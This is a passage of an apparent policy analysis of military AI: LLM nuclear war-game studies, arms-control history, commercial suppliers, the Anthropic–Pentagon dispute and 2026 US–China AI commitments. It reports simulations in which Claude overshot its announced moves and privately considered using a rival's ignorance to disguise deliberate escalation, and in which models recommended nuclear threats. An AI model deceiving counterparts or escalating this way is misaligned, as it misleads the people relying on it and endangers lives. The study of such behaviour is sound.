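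League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used a different design from Payne's and got a different result. In their game, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the models set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The models avoided war, even after the organisers gave one side tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game explains the result. Their evidence is thin, but together with Payne's scoring rule it is a good reason not to treat the 95 per cent figure as a measure of how models generally behave in crises.

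Players in Payne's games always had the same way of signalling, so the games cannot show what a better channel would have changed. They do show how signals can mislead rivals. At low levels of violence, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, and rivals learned to trust those announcements. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

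The simulation also included accidents, in which between 5 and 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions became more violent than intended, and only the player responsible knew this was unintentional. A real government might use a hotline to explain such an accident, as Khrushchev could have done after the American plane was shot down over Cuba, but a hotline does little for safety if the side that knows the escalation was accidental prefers not to say so. In several games, Claude noted privately that its rival's ignorance could provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

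### Models as advisers

Governments are more likely to ask a model for advice than to put it in charge. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models as advisers with 151 scenarios written by experts. They gave eight American and Chinese models every version of each scenario five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended using them in under 2 per cent of its answers.

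This result looks far more restrained than Payne's, partly because the chance of nuclear use accumulates over the many decisions in a game. A 20-turn game with two players contains 40 decisions. If each carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 55 per cent of games would include it.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. They also cite evidence that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese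 than in English.

This benchmark includes cooperation only as an option that models can recommend or reject. In 25 scenarios, models advised a state on whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM and Gemini advised against it about 70 per cent of the time. The benchmark did not test the same crisis with and without an agreement in force. Its fixed answers also left out private messages and requests for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The lack of a middle option may therefore partly explain why models so often advised against cooperation.

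### The game that varied a channel

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduced the security dilemma to a choice between attacking and doing nothing. Two players choose at the same time in each round. The game ends when either attacks or after ten rounds of peace, a limit the players do not know about. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking a rival that does nothing, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games without messages and 20 in which both players could post public messages.

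| Result | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 80 | 80 |
| Games that ended in war | 52 (65%) | 34 (42.5%) |
| Wars that began in the first round | 51 | 33 |
| Wars in which one player attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Wars in which both attacked | 27 | 7 |

The fall of 22.5 percentage points is probably not due to chance. If we treat the games as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 38 points. But GPT-5 Mini accounts for half the fall, and Claude Sonnet had no wars in either version, so messages could not have improved its record.

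Chupilkin attributes the fall to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes this doubtful. The entire difference between the two versions arose in the first round, and players could not read each other's messages until the second. The instruction that they could communicate must itself have changed the models' behaviour.

This effect has at least two possible explanations. A player that expects to communicate later has more reason to keep the game going. Alternatively, the mention of messages may simply have steered the models towards text about trust and cooperation. If the first explanation is right, a hotline between governments could calm a crisis before anyone used it, as long as both sides expected it to work.

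The channel cut the number of players that attacked by almost half, from 79 to 41 out of 160. But about as many games as before ended with one side attacking a rival that had held back, because the remaining attackers seldom met another attacker.

In one game, a GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance. The proposal resembles, on a small scale, the notification rules that diplomats suggest for military AI. The players were free to ignore it, and Chupilkin did not test a version in which everyone started with such a rule.

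Telling the players that the game would last exactly ten rounds had a larger effect than messages did, and every such game ended in war. In theory, players have nothing to lose by attacking in the last round, so they have no reason for restraint in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This argument is standard in game theory textbooks, and one Gemini player wrote that it would use it, so the models may have been repeating what they had learned rather than responding to danger.

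### What the models' behaviour can show

League and Dawson saw a clear repetition of history in a set of Napoleonic war games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model in a simulated nuclear crisis may likewise reproduce what Cold War authors wrote about such crises. Running the simulation a thousand times gives a more precise estimate of the model's tendencies but does not make them any more like a government's. A government consists of many people who can object, delay or resign, and who may die if they are wrong. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev and that models may lack anything equivalent.

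The results are more useful as a warning about advice. An officer with an hour to spare can ask a model the same question five times and notice that the answers conflict, but one with two minutes will probably ask only once. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that advice, and one who asks three times has a 49 per cent chance of getting it at least once. A staff that already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one. The chatbot error of 2026 showed that such advice can reach commanders without anyone deciding to let a machine make the decision.

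Time pressure may also change the advice an AI gives. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games and lost every game against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. Even so, a military that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would respond in a real emergency.

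### Public opinion on military AI

Voters could push leaders towards or away from military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026, a few weeks before the American and Israeli attack on Iran. It asked about six uses of military AI, ranging from non-lethal advice to fully autonomous lethal force, which had the least support in every country. People who saw AI as beneficial supported its military use more overall, as did people with hawkish views on foreign policy.

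In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive of military AI. If a breakdown in talks makes the public more suspicious of a rival, it may therefore make military AI more acceptable at home, and the rival's public may react the same way. This is speculative, because the survey compared different people at one time and did not vary cooperation. Jungherr and colleagues also found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity.

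Public unease centres on weapons that kill without human approval, so it is unlikely to restrain decision-support systems such as Maven or the Gospel.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A better test would use people with experience in government or the armed forces. Pairs of teams could play two states in a dispute over a strait, and cooperation on AI would weaken for reasons unrelated to that dispute. Each team would have armed drones that it could set to attack without human approval. Using this setting should bring only a modest military advantage, so that cooperation could still affect whether teams use it.

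The scoring should not reward escalation, and teams should write their own moves rather than pick from a list. All teams should receive the same facts about the balance of forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that AI could change how states perceive that balance, and a team that thought it was falling behind might act for that reason alone.

Each pair of teams would start with a crisis line, inspections and a shared rule, and use them for two calm rounds. Before the crisis, the organisers would draw lots separately for each of the three to decide whether it lapsed, so that each lapsed in half of the games. They would give both teams a neutral explanation for any lapse, so that neither blamed the other.

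| Form of cooperation | If it survives | If it lapses | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Messages arrive at once | Messages arrive one move later | A cable has failed |
| Inspections | Reports on the rival's drones are right 90% of the time | Teams rely on intelligence that is right 60% of the time | The inspectors' funding has run out |
| Shared rule | Both sides have promised to give notice before switching to automatic | The promise no longer applies | Its agreed term has ended |

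The inspections should be imperfect because military AI is so hard to verify.

The main outcome would be whether either team switched its drones to automatic during the crisis without first warning the other. Every game must keep some way to send a warning, because otherwise cutting the line would make every switch unannounced by definition and build the claim into the experiment. The organisers should also count all switches to automatic, announced or not, to see whether cooperation makes teams hold back or only makes them give notice. Before each move, the organisers should ask both teams how likely the rival is to switch first, which corresponds to p in the decision model.

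With 24 pairs of teams for each of the eight combinations of surviving and lapsed cooperation, the experiment would need 192 games. Each comparison, such as between games with and without the crisis line, would have 96 games on each side, enough to measure a difference to within about 14 percentage points. Testing whether the line works better when the rule also survives would take roughly four times as many games. Language models could play cheap trial runs to expose unclear instructions, but their results should not count towards the answer.

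The experiment would support the claim if unannounced use were clearly more common where cooperation had lapsed. A difference close to zero for all three forms of cooperation would count against the claim, because it would rule out an average effect of 15 points or more from any of them. If teams with a working line were less afraid of their rival but switched their drones to automatic just as often, the result would favour military need over fear as the explanation.

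## Commercial interests in chemical, biological and AI arms control

The companies that build the leading AI models sell mainly to civilians, so limits on military AI could affect their wider business. Companies with mostly civilian customers have both helped and hindered arms control before. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), while drug and biotechnology firms' worries about trade secrets helped lead the United States to reject inspections for biological weapons in 2001. Like the chemical manufacturers, AI companies depend little on military sales, but inspectors could learn a lot from them, as they could from drug companies.

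This evidence mostly counts against the claim that weaker cooperation makes unilateral use more likely. Whether or not governments are negotiating, companies keep improving software that armed forces can adopt. A supplier can refuse some uses, but when Anthropic did so in 2026, the Pentagon turned to its competitors.

### How chemical makers came to accept inspectors

In the 1960s the American chemical industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty that bans the use of chemical weapons in war. Twenty years later it was helping diplomats write a treaty that would ban the weapons altogether and open its plants to inspectors. Its reputation had suffered badly by then. Several companies had made Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed over Vietnam, and in 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical weapons were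 a tiny part of the industry's sales, so companies gave up little by opposing them.

Governments and chemical companies met in Canberra in September 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that a statement at the meeting called for a treaty to destroy all chemical weapons and the plants that made them. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, considers the industry's support critical to many countries' ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is hard to prove because governments had other reasons to ratify, but the industry's support did weaken the objection that the treaty would harm business.

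The industry also gave practical help. The International Council of Chemical Associations' *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* acknowledges that some very common chemicals can serve as weapons, either directly or after further processing. Inspectors therefore have to establish what a plant is making, but its owner wants to keep the production methods secret. In early 1989 an American plant held a trial inspection to see whether inspectors could do their job without learning those methods.

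Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and international inspectors visit some of them. A member that suspects cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host can protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or allowing tests only for listed chemicals, but it has to address the suspicion another way.

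Companies had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* estimated that the convention would affect about 2,000 American companies. The main trade association, whose members had more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, still supported it, as did the associations of drug and biotechnology companies.

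At least one company also refused to supply the army. In 1990 Occidental would not sell it thionyl chloride, an ingredient for a new nerve-gas shell. (This was also one of the chemicals that the US government wrongly believed were aboard the *Yinhe* in 1993.) Officials tried to force the sale, then gave up without looking for a foreign supplier. That June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons. The refusal probably succeeded because the US government was already close to abandoning the weapon.

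### Why the biological protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no verification measures. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The draft combined declarations of facilities that could make weapons, investigations of suspected cheating, and visits to sites that were not under suspicion.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that the United States also rejected the idea of a legally binding protocol. About fifty countries had supported finishing the negotiations, though some diplomats suspected that a few had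 done so only because they expected the Americans to prevent it. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* describes how the talks then collapsed.

Biotechnology companies had more to fear from inspectors than most chemical companies did. A chemical company often sells a well-known compound, and inspectors can test for a banned one without learning much about the company's product. A biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be a microbe it has spent years developing, and an inspector could carry away enough of it on a swab to grow more. Biological inspections might also achieve less, because a weapons maker can grow a large batch from a small vial and then sterilise the equipment. Inspectors might then find nothing, even at a plant that had made weapons.

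Seachrist, reporting for the trade publication BioWorld, describes a letter in which industry accepted extensive declarations and challenge inspections but opposed random or routine visits as unlikely to catch cheats. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council, or 31 members, vote to stop it. American drug companies favoured requiring a three-quarters vote to start one, so 11 members of a council the same size could have blocked an inspection.

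In 1994 Russian officials toured a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit poorly, and companies became warier of foreign inspectors.

In USINFO (2001), Mahley denies that drug-industry lobbying determined the decision. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but he may have been largely right, because the Pentagon and the CIA had secret research on defences against biological weapons that inspections might have exposed. Companies probably had more influence earlier, when their demands for limits on access weakened the draft and made it easier for officials to call it ineffective.

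The two associations that had supported chemical inspections were thus among the critics of biological ones. Dando and Whitby (2024) add that Mahley later said he was concerned that many people saw the CWC as a model for the biological protocol. CSIS later asked more than a dozen industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections of biological facilities, and concluded that drug and biotechnology companies could play as useful a part as chemical companies had. The conflict over secrets may therefore have been easier to solve than the failure of 2001 suggests.

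### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit

Nuclear technology began as a state monopoly. A 1946 American law gave the government ownership of the material that fuels bombs and reactors, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954. Governments did not have to persuade an established industry to accept controls.

In 1967, during negotiations on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that West Germany could still accept inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's other forces. Inspections also reassured Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

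Vaynman and Volpe explain such outcomes with two variables. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it widely, an inspector checking one use may learn secrets about many others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
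|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to limits | Warships, artillery: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology: close inspection of a narrow range of activities | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953: a "dead zone" where limits mostly fail |

Vaynman and Volpe divide 24 technologies into 29 cases because some changed over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed, partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock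 with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of superpower talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

AI would belong in the dead zone. Its military versions are hard to tell from civilian ones, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between the two unusually small. AI also has many uses in both areas, so an inspector who examined a model's inner workings might learn about much more than the weapon in question. Chatham House, a British think tank, says China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves.

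This framework only partly explains the difference between chemical and biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note that both weapons had a narrow military role while the related civilian industries were widespread, yet they count chemical technology as having few uses and modern biotechnology as having many. Other differences may explain more, such as how little material a biological weapon requires and how much secret defensive research the United States wanted to protect.

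AI is also missing from their data, because they exclude technologies that only improve other weapons. Their forecast that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" therefore extends a pattern from five dead-zone cases to a different kind of technology. The forecast is probably right about inspecting models but less convincing for a limit on something visible, such as the number of armed drones at a base.

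Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should limit actions that others can observe rather than what they own. A promise to give notice before using autonomous weapons fits this advice, though a rival would usually learn of a broken promise only after the weapons had been used.

### Civilian money and military models

Garcia explains in *AI in military decision-making* that private companies create most military AI, which armed forces then adapt. Governments could not easily replace the investment behind it. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Those four companies' plans alone exceed an earlier estimate, cited by Chatham House, that the largest cloud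 companies would spend $527 billion in 2026.

Military contracts are small by comparison. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts of similar size that summer. Each is worth about 1/3,600 of what the four cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough, because not all of the cloud companies' spending is for AI and some defence firms have much larger contracts. But it shows that civilian customers and investors are paying for most of the computing that military versions depend on.

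A pause in military orders would do little to slow the underlying technology. An armed force that already has secure computers may need months to install its first model and connect it to its own data, but much less time to update the model.

Because their military contracts are small, most leading AI companies could give up some military uses and still make nearly all their sales, as the chemical makers of the 1980s could. A company that earned most of its money from the Pentagon could hardly risk losing that customer. AI companies' shareholders may also mind a lost contract less than a scandal that drives away civilian customers.

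### The Pentagon's acceleration strategy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out to turn civilian products into military tools more quickly. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force. He called military AI a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and said the armed forces should draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are spending.

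It begins with seven projects, each under a single leader who has to report progress every month:

- Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents (software that carries out tasks with limited supervision) for planning campaigns and attacks.
- Ender's Foundry improves simulations of combat.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
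- Project Grant is meant to replace fixed methods of deterrence with "dynamic pressure".
- GenAI.mil gives AI models to about three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Each project had six months to show a first result. Agent Network is the most clearly connected to the claim, because it covers decision support up to the use of weapons. Project Grant may matter in a crisis too, but the memorandum does not explain what "dynamic pressure" involves.

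The rules for buying AI may have more effect than the projects. Hegseth wants new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. A new board can waive requirements not set by law. The memorandum lists testing among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that an AI does not do quite what its users intend.

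Defense One (2026) counts "responsible AI" among the obstacles that the strategy is meant to remove, but the memorandum deals with it under a separate heading, where it rejects "utopian idealism" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military use. The memorandum gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. The result may be similar, because suppliers could no longer impose rules stricter than the law.

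The strategy supports part of the argument from fear because it tells officials to accept more technical risk on the grounds that rivals might move faster. This is close to CNAS's warning that competition could cut testing short. But the strategy is weak evidence that a loss of dialogue caused the change. Hegseth signed it about a month before the United States declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM document, and commercial progress would have continued even if talks had gone well. The strategy mentions working with allies but not warning or consulting adversaries, although its classified annex might.

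### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The demand for "any lawful use" conflicted with Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military work.

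The Pentagon holds that the law should set the limits on military operations and that a contractor should not add its own. Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon also feared that the company might change the model to block tasks that commanders considered authorised and necessary. An officer would have reason to avoid software that might block a task halfway through an operation.

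Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions, had misused a national security law and had avoided the normal process for cancelling a contract. It also had a good practical argument: it had stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without calling Anthropic a threat to the supply chain.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

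The appeals court did not dispute Lin's findings about motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but that the law depended on what the company did, not why. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an Argentine site's copy of an American news report.

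The September ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. It did not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's decision remained in effect. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The courts decided what the two laws allow, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

The dispute is a useful test of whether a supplier can restrain a government that wants more freedom. Anthropic gave up a contract, which suggests that it meant what it said. But according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, OpenAI took its place, and the Pentagon also planned to use xAI's model, Grok, on classified and unclassified networks. Anthropic's refusal changed which models the Pentagon could use, but no public evidence shows that it prevented any particular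 use of AI.

Even if Anthropic had won, its terms would still have allowed most unilateral uses. They did not require the United States to warn another state, and they allowed Claude to help find targets if people approved the strikes, as it did in Iran. A supplier could in principle require buyers to notify an adversary, but no government is likely to accept that.

### Chinese developers and models anyone can download

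A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. An armed force can keep a copy on a closed network, train it further on military data and remove many of its built-in refusals, possibly without the company ever finding out.

Both sides of the US–China rivalry have used Meta's Llama models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built from an early version of Llama. Meta prohibited military use in its terms but had no practical way to enforce them in China. That November, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and Scale AI presented Defense Llama, a version for military planning.

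Simmons-Edler and colleagues list both ChatBIT and Defense Llama as demonstrations, not deployed systems. Their information ends in 2024, and China no longer needs American models for this purpose. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen procurement notices from the Chinese armed forces that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. A notice is direct evidence that a military unit wants something, but not that the unit received it, that the software worked or that anyone would rely on it in combat.

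The Chinese armed forces may depend less on private companies than the American forces do. In the list by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the army or state-owned companies developed every Chinese system, while private firms such as Palantir and Shield AI developed several of the American ones. The list gives only examples, so it may omit private Chinese suppliers. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the army the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, which would make such a refusal risky.

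If only American companies can refuse military uses of their AI, their refusals restrain only the United States. American officials could argue that each refusal helps China, which would be a reasonable argument if the refused use gave a real military advantage. The argument would be weaker for autonomous weapons that were too unreliable to use, because refusing to supply those might save American forces from their own mistakes.

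### When a supplier's refusal matters

A refusal matters most when the buyer has few alternatives and no urgent need. The three examples differ on both points.

| Refusal | Alternatives | What the buyer wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occidental, 1990 | Few American producers; no search abroad | A weapon it was close to abandoning | The government gave up |
| Meta's licence, 2024 | Weights already public | A military language model | Researchers built it anyway |
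| Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, xAI and others | Faster use of AI, with fewer limits | The Pentagon turned to competitors |

Competition quickly weakens the effect of companies' refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that each company able to supply a model has a 70 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, and that each decides independently. The chance that the government gets nothing is 70 per cent with one supplier, 34 per cent with three and 17 per cent with five. It returns to 70 per cent if the companies all keep to a common rule that is as likely to forbid the use as a single company is to refuse it. It falls to zero if a good enough open-weight model is available.

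Real companies influence each other's decisions. When one refuses a contract, its competitors may refuse too out of embarrassment, or they may find the contract more attractive. In 2026 the Pentagon found willing competitors, perhaps partly because they had seen from the designation what could happen to them if they refused.

A common rule would solve part of this problem, because companies could accept limits without losing sales to one another. The chemical industry's support for the CWC shows that companies can want such a rule. Chatham House notes that most major AI companies have agreed to follow a voluntary European code on transparency, safety and security, but the code falls under a law that excludes military uses. Chatham House also expects companies to resist verification because secrecy helps them compete.

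AI companies are therefore more likely to support a rule about how armed forces use their models than one that opens the models to inspectors. They could agree, for example, to sell targeting software only if it records who approved each strike. A government could examine these records after an accident without seeing the model's weights. A rival government would find the records much harder to trust, because the state that used the software would control them.

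Chatham House thinks lasting rules for AI may come only after a crisis. The chemical industry's history partly supports this, since Agent Orange and Bhopal helped change its position. But the change took decades and coincided with the end of the Cold War. Drug companies had no comparable scandal over biological weapons, which may be another reason they saw less to gain from inspections.

Once a war or crisis has begun, commercial supply does more to enable military use of AI than a supplier's refusal does to prevent it. The government may already have the model on its own networks, as the Pentagon did when it used Claude in Iran hours after Trump's ban, and this is when it has the strongest reasons to override a supplier. In the decision formula, civilian investment raises B, the military gain from acting, while a supplier's refusal can lower B only if no adequate substitute is available.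 A company that wants to influence what a government does in a crisis has to settle the terms years earlier, when the government is choosing its software and can still wait for a different product.

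## The US–China promise of human control and the AI incident channel

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government appears to have published a text containing this promise, and Chinese state media reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. The two governments have also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but by late November neither seems to have announced that the channel was in operation.

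If the claim is right, such contacts should make each state less likely to use military AI in a crisis without warning the other. They are too new to have had a measurable effect, and there is little reason yet to expect a large one, because China has refused or ignored American calls in several past confrontations and a promise of human control is very hard to check.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

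| Date | What the two sides did | What they put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials held one day of talks on AI | No joint statement |
| November 2024, Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the meeting |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue | A Chinese announcement |
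| September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue's next exchange and on an incident channel | Matching lists of results |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military AI | Nothing on military AI |

The United States and China wanted different things from the Geneva talks, which had no second round. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China as treating the AI dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. The National Security Council and the State Department, which led for the United States, treated the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing risk.

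The Lima statement is still the clearest commitment on military AI that both governments have published. It is narrow because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government had proposed giving to a machine, and it includes no way to verify compliance.

Official AI talks then lapsed for about two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. The two countries still met in larger forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a United Nations dialogue on AI that summer, to which all 193 member states were invited.

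Both countries expanded their military AI during the gap, but this is weak evidence for the claim. The Pentagon's acceleration strategy and the war in Iran had other causes, and the United States and China had no crisis with each other in which either could have shown restraint.

When talks resumed in September, the two governments described the results in almost the same words, so officials had probably negotiated the wording. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which each include a communication channel for incidents. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the countries "established" a dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". According to the Chinese text, they agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

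The two governments differ mainly over what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI (super intelligence), according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used only "AI". The difference may matter if an incident involves a simple system, because an official who wanted to avoid a call could argue that a drone with basic image recognition is not super intelligence.

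### What Bessent claimed and what China confirmed

Bessent made his claim in a CNBC interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it. The versions sound alike but would forbid different things. The table compares them for two uses of autonomous weapons, with Xinhua's wording in the last row.

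| Wording | A ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles | An officer launches drones that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| People involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed if the action is minor | Forbidden if the action is major |
| No "major military operation" launched without a person | Allowed | Allowed |
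| AI "always remains under human control" | Unclear | Unclear |

Since 1980, American warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Bessent is very unlikely to have meant to ban them. The third version is therefore probably closest to what he meant, and it forbids almost nothing that either country is known to do. For example, political leaders ordered the war against Iran, the military says people approved the strikes, and officers prepared the mistaken boarding of the Chinese ship. A government could keep the promise and still launch thousands of autonomous weapons on one person's order, without warning its rival.

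The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports nearly the same words. In both, Xi makes a proposal and does not mention weapons or armed forces. He had made a similar remark about AI development in general at the White House eight weeks earlier.

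Rediff (2026) reports both Bessent's words and Xinhua's but does not reconcile them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. Xinhua's sentence is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it.

The more likely explanation is that the leaders exchanged general remarks and Bessent made them sound more definite. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which suggests that they had yet to negotiate them. Trump gave no details or date. Xi may instead have agreed privately to more than Beijing wanted to publish, but China published the nuclear commitment of 2024, so it does not object in principle to putting such promises in writing.

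American policy elsewhere shows little sign of a firm new position. That week, American diplomats in Geneva still wanted only voluntary guidelines for autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

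Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than an opponent. Without clear rules on which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. The same risk applies equally to American commanders, who praised the speed of AI targeting in Iran.

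### What the incident channel lacks

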